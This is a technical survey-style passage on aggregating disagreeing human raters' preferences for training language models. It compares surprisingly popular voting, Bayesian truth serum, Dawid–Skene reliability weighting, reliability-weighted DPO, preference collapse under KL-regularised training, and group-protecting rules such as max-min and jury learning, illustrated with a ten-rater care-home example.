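Forecasts of later consequences come closer to what a developer cares about. Raters could predict whether users who receive answer A will say three months later that it helped, and the developer could then ask those users. This is slow and expensive because the developer has to wait, keep in touch with users about a private matter, and randomly assign different answers to similar users. The random assignment is needed because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same user after a different answer.

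Such forecasts would favor raters who know people in the user's situation and disadvantage those whose objection has nothing to do with consequences. For example, a rater may believe that a chatbot shouldn't judge a family even if users turn out to be grateful for it. Someone also has to choose which consequence to measure, and users' satisfaction, the parent's health and peace between the siblings could each favor different raters.

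### When the minority answer wins

Two related methods are meant to find the best answer, or the most informed raters, without any known answers. In both, raters give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted.

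Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" wins even though most people rejected it.

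The argument for the rule involves two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it is not. Suppose that 90% of people in the first world would say it is the capital, and 60% in the second. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote will be near 60%, below the average prediction, so the rule correctly picks "no".

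Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Majority votes can go wrong because they count knowledge that all the voters share once for every voter. In the art questions, for example, the professionals all knew that expensive works are rare. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

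Suppose the care-home raters predict what share will prefer A to C. The six who prefer A expect 80%, and the four who prefer C expect 60%. The average prediction is 72%, but only 60% choose A, so C is surprisingly popular and wins with four of the ten votes.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, turns the same comparison into a score for each rater. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give it in this form:

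score = log(actual share / predicted share) + Σ actual share × log(own prediction / actual share)

The first term concerns the answer the rater gave, and its predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second term covers all the answers, and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. In the care-home case, each of the six raters gets −0.28 and each of the four gets +0.42. If the developer used the exponentials of these scores as weights, each of the four would count twice as much as each of the six, and C would win the weighted vote.

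Prelec designed the serum so that raters maximise their expected score by answering truthfully, provided everyone else does too and the assumptions below hold. This could help developers set raters' bonuses, whatever pooling rule they use.

Both methods make strong assumptions. Some fact must settle which answer is right, and each person's answer must be evidence about it. People must share the same background beliefs and differ only in the private evidence they have seen. The group must also be large, although later variants of the serum work with few people. Mytsyk and colleagues could meet most of these conditions because their respondents were repeated samples from one language model given the same prompt. They used the serum as a training reward to stop the model from giving in to users, and the share of true/false answers it changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%.

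Ten people with different upbringings do not have the same background beliefs. More importantly, there may be no fact that makes C better than A. If there isn't, the "surprise" only reflects the raters' mistake about how common their opinions are. C wins in the example because raters overestimated how many people like frank verdicts, and that mistake is not a reason for a chatbot to avoid giving them.

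The rule can also promote views that few people have heard of. In a comment on Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the method, a reader asks how the rule would handle the question of whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 5% of people say yes and expect 10% to agree, while 95% say no and expect only 1% to say yes. The average prediction is about 1.5%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The shared-beliefs assumption rules this case out in theory, but real raters may well answer this way about conspiracy theories and medical myths.

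The post allows the method to be used on questions such as the morality of abortion. The main risk it describes is collusion, because paying people for their predictions rewards the largest group that can coordinate its answers. Raters who work for the same vendor and share a chat group could coordinate in this way.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out that, even on factual questions, the rule recovers the truth only for a narrow range of ways information can be spread across a crowd. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends the rule to rankings of several answers, which would suit prompts like the care-home one, but still assumes that one ranking is correct.

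The surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time and majority vote 85% when Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four AI judges in *Beyond Majority Voting*. The judges chose between two answers and had accuracies from 60% to 90%. Instead of asking each judge to predict the others' answers, they inferred the predictions from how often the judges' answers coincided. They suggest that the rule works by correcting a misconception most of the crowd shares, and that capable models have fewer of those. A developer should therefore check whether most raters share a misconception before letting a minority answer win.

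### Weighting the facts and counting the values

The calibration questions considered so far fail on contested judgments for much the same reason. They measure knowledge, care or foresight, but the developer uses the results to weight raters' values. A possible remedy is to split each judgment in two. Raters give their beliefs about the facts and, separately, say how good each answer would be if the facts were one way or the other. The developer weights the beliefs by each rater's performance on the calibration questions and weights the values equally.

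For answer A, the factual question might be how likely users are to regret a decision they made after a frank verdict. Suppose the six are sure that they won't and the four are sure that they will. The developer pools these beliefs into one probability of regret, p. Each rater's score for A becomes

(1 − p) × score if users don't regret it + p × score if they do

and A's final score is the plain average over the ten raters. The table tries three explanations for the original ratings, all of which have the six giving A a 5 and the four giving it a 1.

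| Why the raters disagree | The six: no regret / regret | The four: no regret / regret | A's score if the six hold 80% of the factual weight | A's score if the four hold 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Values only | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Both | 5 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

If the raters disagree only about facts, separating facts from values gives the same result as ordinary performance weights, and A can overtake C. This is appropriate because all ten want the same thing and some are mistaken about how to get it. If they disagree only about values, the weights have no effect and A stays at 3.4. In the mixed case, when good calibration scores give the six 80% of the weight, A rises to 3.8 at most and stays behind C, whereas weighting the whole judgment would have put A ahead. The four therefore keep their say over values even if they do badly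 on the calibration questions.

Splitting a pair costs more because each rater answers three questions about A instead of one, and the developer needs calibration questions about regret or something close to it. The developer could save money by splitting only the pairs on which raters disagree strongly.

Questions of fact are easiest to separate from questions of value when the fact is narrow. For example, raters can judge whether an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the developer can check their judgments. How much that mistake should count against an otherwise kind and clear answer is a question of value.

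Many words in rating instructions combine questions of fact with questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters read "helpful" in different ways. Judging helpfulness can involve deciding whether an answer was informative, which is partly a matter of fact, and whether informing someone is the right way to help them, which is a value judgment. "Harmful" and "biased" raise the same difficulty. A developer would have to replace such words with several plainer questions, and raters could disagree about whether those questions cover everything that matters.

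The choice of facts also favours some values over others. Asking about regret assumes that the user's later feelings are what matter. A rater who cares about the parent's wishes can express that concern only in the two conditional scores, where it looks like an unexplained dislike of A.

Finally, raters may distort their factual answers to get the result they want. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that methods for pooling information normally assume participants don't care which answer wins, and it designs a voting method for people who do. Preference raters do care, at least on contested questions. In the mixed case, suppose the four privately agree with the six that users won't regret the decision. If they say so, A scores 4.2 and beats C. If they hold 80% of the factual weight and claim to be sure that users will regret it, A scores 2.6. Calibration questions would not expose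 them, because they could answer those honestly and exaggerate only on the questions that decide the outcome.

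## Weighting raters by how far they agree with others

Most preference datasets contain no calibration questions, so a developer cannot score the raters against known answers. Machine-learning researchers have long estimated reliability in such cases by measuring how far each rater agrees with the others. Weighting raters this way requires only that some items have labels from several raters and that every label has a rater identifier.

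### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that every observer has fixed error rates. The procedure starts from a guess at the true labels, often the majority's, and then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

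1. Score each rater against the current guess.
2. Guess the labels again, giving more influence to raters with better scores.

Suppose raters choose between two answers, and a is a rater's estimated accuracy. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the second step calculates

odds that A is better = product of a/(1 − a) over raters who chose A × product of (1 − a)/a over raters who chose B

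If one rater with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy choose B, the procedure gives odds of 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1 that A is better. That is a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B. A vote from a rater with less than 50% accuracy counts for the other answer, as it does with the log-odds weights that Li used for AI judges.

The full model gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy figure, so it can represent a rater who labels too many pairs as ties.

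Dawid–Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters with different accuracies and gave each item three, five or seven votes. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. It also beat a simpler rule that raised a rater's weight by a fixed amount each time the rater agreed with the consensus, because that rule tended to give both expert and mediocre raters the maximum weight.

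Researchers also use the method when it is less clear that a true label exists. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to set the final labels for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people in video clips were. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as measuring agreement between peers, "a popularity contest for labels".

### Learning rewards and competence together

Preference data call for scores as well as labels. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence β for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

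P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

The scores rA and rB are the same for all raters. A rater with β = 1 follows those scores, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 prefers the lower-scoring answer. The program alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each rater's competence, β.

The gains were small with real crowd workers. Workers judged which of two faces was older or which of two passages was harder to read, and both tasks had known correct answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of face pairs correctly, and the new method ordered 79.21% correctly. On the passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%, though an older competence model reached 70.02%. The face dataset already excluded workers who had failed on obvious pairs, which left less for the method to correct.

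The competence models' advantage became clear when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately reversed their answers. In other simulations, with few comparisons and no hostile workers, the ordinary model did better because the competence models had more quantities to estimate from the same data.

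*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to train simulated robots, with a neural network supplying the scores. The experts were all simulated too. In one test, three experts were reliable and the fourth systematically preferred the worse behaviour. On a manipulation task, ordinary training almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded about 85% of the time.

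An expert who is reliably wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessing experts with a reliably wrong one raised the final score from 263 to 533, because the method could reverse the wrong expert's labels and learn from them.

### Reliability weights in policy training

Three recent methods estimate reliability for DPO and related ways of training a policy. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first run Dawid–Skene with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. They drop the pairs it labels as ties. They then give each remaining pair a training weight that rises with the agreement among its raters, counting reliable raters more heavily when measuring agreement.

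The experiments used labels from 227 real raters in MultiPref and labels from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so each label's position in the list stood in for a rater. Each position may contain labels from many people, so the HelpSteer2 reliability scores are weak evidence of any individual's reliability.

On Arena-Hard, an automated test with difficult prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref improved from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other combinations of model, dataset and training method also improved, though a few got slightly worse. Part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs, since the share of MultiPref pairs counted as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Just removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, about half the improvement.

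Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate during training how likely each label is to be correct. If p is the probability that the policy gives to the rater's choice, and η is the rater's reliability, the confidence in the label is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. A rater's new reliability is the average w over all their labels. Raters therefore gain influence when they agree with the policy, which has learned from everyone's labels, and lose it when they disagree. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another automated benchmark, by up to 7.0 percentage points, and it also helped with labels from real raters in MultiPref.

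Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight each comparison individually and don't track raters. They train a policy with DPO, lower the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the policy's preferences, and train again. To simulate unreliable labels, they reversed 10% to 30% of 19,852 comparisons at random. Their model won 54.1% of the time on average against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, while a model trained with DPO on the altered labels won 40.7% against the same opponent.

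Their method marked down about 30% of the reversed labels but also 11% to 13% of the unaltered ones, so at least half of the labels it marked down were unaltered. A theorem in the same paper suggests why contested pairs are especially difficult. If a true preference holds with only 60% probability, even the best test using one label will be wrong 40% of the time about whether that label was reversed.

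### Six raters against four

All these methods can misclassify a consistent minority as bad raters. Suppose the ten care-home raters judge twenty contested pairs, and the same six outvote the same four every time. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority labels, so it initially counts the six as right on all 20 pairs and the four as right on none. If we add one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each rater's record, to avoid accuracies of exactly 0 or 1, the six have an accuracy of 21/22, or 95%, and the four have 1/22, or 5%.

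In the next guess, each of the six votes for the majority's answer multiplies its odds by 21. Each of the four votes against it does the same, because the procedure estimates that those four raters usually choose the wrong answer. The odds become 21¹⁰ to 1, or about 17 trillion to 1. With the six votes alone they would be 21⁶ to 1, or about 86 million to 1, so counting the four votes against the answer raises its odds.

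If only two of the four raters label a new pair, and both prefer A, the procedure gives odds of 441 to 1 that B is better.

The same labels fit the model equally well if the four raters are always right and the six always wrong. Only the starting point leads the method to treat the six as right. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version that starts from random accuracies between 50% and 100%. If the starting accuracies happened to be much higher for the four, this version could reach the opposite answers.

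The result is less extreme if the raters also agree on many pairs. With eighty added pairs on which all ten choose the same answer, the four have an accuracy of about 79%. Their votes now count toward the answers they chose, but the procedure still puts the odds for the majority's answer on a contested pair at nearly 5 billion to 1. A policy trained on these guesses would learn from a six-to-four split as if it were unanimous.

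Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that raters can differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A low reliability score could reflect any of these.

### Which methods reverse labels

All five methods for preference data can turn a rater's label into evidence for the other answer, but under different conditions:

| Method | What gets a score | When a label counts for the other answer | Unreliable labels in the tests |
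|---|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues | Each rater | Competence is below 0 | Real, then simulated spammers |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Each expert | Trust is below 0 | Simulated |
| Huang and colleagues | Each rater | The rater's error table makes the label more likely when the other answer is better | Real |
| Cao and colleagues | Each rater and label | Reliability is below 0.5 | Real on MultiPref |
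| Luo and colleagues | Each comparison | Weight is below 0.5 | Simulated |

Cao and colleagues say that a low confidence w "flips the optimization direction", but by their formulas the push on the policy is proportional to w − p, which is negative only if the rater's reliability η is below 0.5. A minority rater's reliability can fall below 0.5 quickly. If the policy keeps giving the four raters' choices a probability of 40%, and these are their only labels, a starting reliability of 0.8 falls to 0.44 after four full updates.

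It is unclear how often raters with real minority views have their labels reversed. In MultiPref, most of the reliability scores that Huang and colleagues estimated were between 0.5 and 0.8. Someone choosing at random among three labels would score about 0.33, so wholesale reversal was probably rare. Luo and colleagues chose settings for their language-model test that lowered weights without reversing any labels. Hosseini and colleagues found that an expert who only sometimes opposed the others received a trust value near zero or slightly above it. People who dissent only on contested questions are therefore more likely to lose influence than to have their labels reversed.

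### When reversal is what a developer wants

If the four raters are saboteurs, these methods handle them correctly. Dropping their ratings would waste information, and counting them equally would train the model to write worse answers. The same is true of raters who have misread the scale and consistently mark the better answer as worse.

The papers justify this weighting by assuming that a true preference exists. Cao and colleagues define it as the label a developer would get without annotation errors. Huang and colleagues describe theirs as a statistical summary "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but their model treats every departure from that summary as a rater's error.

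Even when a true preference exists, the methods need a majority of reliable raters. Hosseini and colleagues call theirs "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". Reversing every score and every expert's trust leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so one cannot tell from the data which version is right. In simulations with ten experts, the method found the intended scores about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. With one reliable expert and three opposed ones, it failed in all 200 runs.

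A developer may have good reason to think that most raters are reliable on a question of fact. But if ten raters split six to four on a question of values, the split doesn't show that the six are reliable or that the four are deliberately giving bad ratings.

### Weighting by agreement with a global model

Weighting by agreement also appears in work meant to serve minorities. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries on labels from the PRISM dataset. An existing reward model, which they call global, determines how much each label counts:

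weight = exp((global score of the preferred answer − global score of the other answer) / β), with a maximum of 1

Suppose the global model scores the frank verdict A 2 points above B, which declines to judge. With β = 1, a label preferring B gets a weight of 0.14. The six raters who prefer A keep full weight, and the share of the total held by the four who prefer B falls from 40% to 8%. The weight never goes below zero, so this method cannot reverse labels.

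Oh and colleagues argue that small conflicts with the global model reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views. They want a country's model to keep widely shared values, and they present the weighting as a safeguard against entrenching harmful content for the sake of representation. But the weight depends only on the size of the conflict, and the method doesn't check whether the preferred answer is harmful.

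They combined the weighting with a filter that removes labels on which the country's raters agree with the global model. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of their two reward models.

| Training | All test pairs | Pairs where the rater contradicts the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All the country's labels, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
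| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone lost about a third of the distinctive preferences that ordinary training had learned and slightly lowered overall accuracy. With the larger model, weighting barely changed overall accuracy. Combining weighting with the filter improved both measures, but much of the gain in distinctive preferences came from the filter, which makes the model train mainly on labels that contradict the global model.

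Oh and colleagues warn that a high score in the last column is not necessarily a success, because the model may have become skewed towards extreme opinions. The concern is fair for the model trained with filtering only, which did badly overall. But a strongly held minority view will also strongly contradict the global model, and the weight cannot distinguish it from a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide the minorities within it.

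### Safeguards

A developer can protect minority views by estimating reliability only on uncontested items, such as pairs on which at least nine in ten raters agree. Requiring unanimity would not work, because every rater would then get a perfect score. Golden questions with near-certain answers serve the same purpose. In the example with eighty agreed pairs, all ten raters would get the same score and so the same weight.

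The developer should then use those scores only to weight the vote. If all ten raters have an accuracy of 81/82, Dawid–Skene's guessing step turns a six-to-four split into odds of 6,561 to 1 for the majority's answer, because it treats any disagreement as a mistake by raters who rarely make one. A weighted vote would give that answer a 60% share.

A floor on the weights limits the damage when the scores are wrong. A floor of zero prevents reversal but can still leave a group with no influence. If every rater must have at least half the weight of the most trusted one, the four would keep at least a quarter of the total. The six would then hold at most 75%, the point at which answer A's mean rating equals that of C, which sets out both sides. So even a fairly generous floor can affect which answer wins. It also lets spammers keep some influence, so the developer should remove obvious spammers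 first.

The developer can address the problem more directly by fitting a separate set of scores for each group of raters who tend to agree, and judging each rater's reliability against their own group. In the example with twenty contested pairs, the six and the four would form two groups, and all ten raters would be judged perfectly reliable. Liu and colleagues point to one way of handling such variation, hierarchical models, which estimate individual differences and shared tendencies together. However, saboteurs who coordinate their answers would also look like a consistent group.

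Developers can also measure a rater's reliability without comparing raters, which works even if nobody else labels the same pair of answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers reliability from a deliberate difference between the two language models that write the answers. Developers still have to assume how a careful rater would respond to that difference, and a minority might respond differently.

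Whatever the method, someone should check which raters received low scores and why. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so the scores reflected a lack of data more than poor work. For low-scoring raters who labelled more, repeating items can help distinguish carelessness from a consistent minority view. Saboteurs can be consistent too, but they would probably also choose the worse response when the better one is obvious, such as a wrong sum over a correct one.

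## What policy training does with the pooled reward

A reward model can represent its raters faithfully and still produce a policy that serves only the majority. Users see the policy's answers, not the reward model's scores, and policy training determines how much a small difference in score changes how often each answer appears. Halpern and colleagues warn that this stage can magnify pooling errors that looked minor in the reward model.

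### From scores to answers

The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, the language model as it stood before this stage. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, and β sets how much this costs. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

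probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the care-home example, a faithful Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the comparison between answers A (the frank verdict) and C (both sides) scores A 0.41 points above C, as calculated earlier. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the trained policy's odds of writing A are exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β), to 1. With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the policy reproduces the raters' split. With β = 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, to 1. The table adds a pair on which raters split 51 to 49.

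| β | Majority's answer, raters split 60–40 | Majority's answer, raters split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 98.2% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. Majority labels can therefore cause harm even at β = 1. A reward model trained on them might score A 3 points above C, and the policy would then write A 95% of the time.

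A larger β also leaves more probability on answers that no rater ranks first. The scores fitted earlier to all thirty labels were 1.24 for A, 0 for B (which declines to judge) and 1.55 for C. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, the trained policy writes A 38% of the time, B 11% and C 51%, although all ten raters prefer C to B. With β = 0.1, it writes C 96% of the time and almost never writes B.

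### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it preference collapse when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. In the paper's simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. If training maximises the reward with no penalty, the policy writes only that answer.

They attribute collapse mostly to the reference policy. If the reference policy writes C nine times as often as A and β = 1, the trained policy writes A only 14% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer A. Collapse can therefore also go against the majority. The trained policy matches the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference policy writes A and C equally often.

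When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the reference policy often assigned one answer almost all of the pair's probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes an exact text less likely. The uneven split is weak evidence that the models were that much more likely to express one view than another, because a view can be worded in many ways and its probability is the sum over all of them.

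Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to −log of the policy's probability for the answer. The best policy then writes answers in proportion to exp(reward), regardless of what the reference policy preferred. Because the bonus can also encourage meaningless text, they applied it only to answers that the reference policy found reasonably likely. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's (0 is a perfect match) fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This measure cannot detect whether the reward model had already lost a minority view.

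*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward naturally concentrates a policy on few outcomes. This would explain why collapse persists even when developers tune the penalty carefully.

Avoiding collapse can lower the chance that a random user gets the answer they prefer. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer C, a policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time gives a random user their preferred answer 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. A policy that always writes A does so 60% of the time, but users who prefer C never get it, whereas they get it 40% of the time under the first policy.

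A collapsed policy would matter less if users could easily ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they can in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models from three families to favour one side and tested them during training. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, subjects left out of the training.

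The models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side, especially when the penalty was weaker. In some runs, Dierking and colleagues gave the reward model conflicting data by flipping 25% or 45% of the labels. They flipped labels on random questions, which imitates the size of a minority but not the consistency of its judgments.

When a model failed to follow instructions, it usually also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. In one model, a little extra training on recognition raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% and left the default view largely unchanged. The instructions and the recognition questions had similar wording, so some of the recovery may reflect practice on a similar task. Still, the result suggests that a developer can let one view dominate by default without making the others unavailable.

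### What to maximise when the reward is a distribution

A distributional reward model gives the developer a choice, because training needs one number per answer and a distribution offers several.

| Number taken from the ten ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Median | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 2 | 4 |

C scores highest under both the mean and the 20% quantile, but the ranking of A and B depends on which is used. If the policy could write only A or B, training would favour A under the mean and B under the 20% quantile.

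The quantile determines how large a group must be to block an answer. Four of the ten raters gave A a 1, so every quantile below 40% gives A a 1 and every quantile above 40% gives it a 5. A 20% quantile would ignore a lone dissenter among the ten. A low quantile protects a minority from answers it hates, but it also gives a low score to an answer that four raters love and six dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of caution against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, and a distributional model trained on labels for both predicted a wide spread of scores for the answers. Judging answers by the low end of that spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful ones. This is only indirect evidence about minority views, because the labels conflicted when raters followed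 different instructions, and the test measured the reward model's choices between answers rather than a trained policy's behavior.

Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean has a similar effect. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the version

adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2β)

for bell-shaped distributions. With β = 1, A falls from 3.4 to 1.5, below B's 2.3. With β = 0.1 it falls to −15.8, far off the five-point scale, because the ratings of A do not form a bell curve. The formula is also meant for uncertainty about the true reward, which more data would reduce. More data would not reduce the disagreement over A.

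The third choice is to keep several complete reward functions, draw one at random according to its weight, and train a policy on it. The two functions described earlier, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would produce one policy that writes A and another that writes C. If the developer assigns users to the policies in those proportions, 60% of users get A, 40% get C and nobody gets B, however small β is. Each policy is also consistent from one prompt to the next. But random assignment ignores what users want, so many of them still get the wrong policy. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead suggest choosing a policy from such a set for each user, based on a few examples of that user's preferences.

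### Rules that protect groups directly

Other rules name the groups to protect, so they need more information about the raters.

| Rule | What the developer needs to know | Result for the care-home prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | Each rater's group, and scores that are comparable between groups | C, which both groups rate 4 |
| Choose a jury | Each rater's background, and enough labels to predict each rater's judgments | C, if the two groups get equal seats and the jury averages its ratings |
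| One policy per group | The group of each rater and of each user | A for the six, C for the four |

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the first rule, max-min, for RLHF in 2024. Its effects are larger when no answer suits everyone. Suppose the policy can write only A, which the six rate 5 and the four rate 1, or B, which they rate 2 and 3. The worse-off group's average rating is highest when the policy writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, which gives both groups an average of 2.6. Always writing A would give the ten raters an average of 3.4.

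The max-min result doesn't depend on the size of each group. It would be the same if the second group contained one rater in a thousand, so a tiny group can in effect veto what everyone else wants. Nash welfare, which multiplies the raters' average rewards together, is less extreme. It gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but the number of people still matters. In the same example, the policy would write A 63% of the time under Nash welfare.

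Small groups also have noisy averages. Suppose twenty groups are equally satisfied, each with a true mean of 3.5 and a standard error of 0.3. The lowest of the twenty estimates will typically be about 2.9, so max-min will train the policy to please a group that only looks dissatisfied.

Errors in the group labels cause the opposite problem. Suppose the developer puts two of the four dissenters in the first group and two of the other six raters in the second. The apparent group means become 3.7 and 3.0 for A, and 2.3 and 2.5 for B. A now has the higher minimum, so if the policy must always give the same answer, max-min switches from B to A. The four dissenters lose their protection because the group means no longer reflect their disagreement with the other six.

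Comparison labels also leave the level of each group's scores undetermined. Adding ten points to every score from the six would fit the labels equally well, but it would make the four look worst off whatever the policy writes, so max-min would serve only them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids such problems, and recommends the plain average over users. Ratings on a common scale help if each rating means the same thing to both groups.

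The number of labels per rater also matters. One comparison per rater cannot show whether raters are indifferent or evenly split. Halpern and colleagues survey research that found two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, under assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of weights explicit. A model predicts how each rater would judge an answer, and the developer decides who sits on the jury. With equal seats for the two camps, A's average falls from 3.4 to 3.0. If the jury takes a majority vote, a camp needs only one extra seat to decide between A and C.

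With a jury, anyone can see who has the seats and argue about it, but somebody must allocate them, usually by demographic traits that predict individual opinions poorly. The jury's verdict also becomes a single score, so training with a small β can still make the policy produce a narrowly preferred response almost every time.

One policy per group gives the highest ratings in the care-home example. The six get A and the four get C, for an average of 4.6, compared with 4.0 if everyone gets C. The four gain nothing, because they get C either way and rate it 4. If the developer assigns 20% of users to the wrong group, the overall average is still 4.2, but the four get A one time in five and their average falls to 3.4. Personalisation with noisy group labels can therefore raise the overall average while leaving a minority worse off.

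Gârbacea would go further and give each user a personalised model, and reports gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on a benchmark of personalised tasks. Gârbacea also lists dangers, including filter bubbles, locking in a user's present values, and psychological manipulation. Gârbacea would keep universal safety limits, and these still need a pooling rule.

### How far average utility can fall short

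A more modest aim than protecting every group is to serve users well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly training on comparisons can fail at this. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utilities multiplied by a number k. A larger k means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The paper writes this number as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight above. The distortion of a method is

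best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Let k = 5, and suppose 20% of users have a utility of 1 for answer x and 0 for everything else, while the other 80% have a utility of 0.1 for every answer except x. Then every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50, although x has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others. The comparisons do not reveal how much the 20% care. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

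(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.53 for k = 5 and close to k/2 when k is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers no other allowed policy can beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it uses no scores. Ordinary reward-based training does worse. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, its distortion can reach about k and is at most of order k². When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

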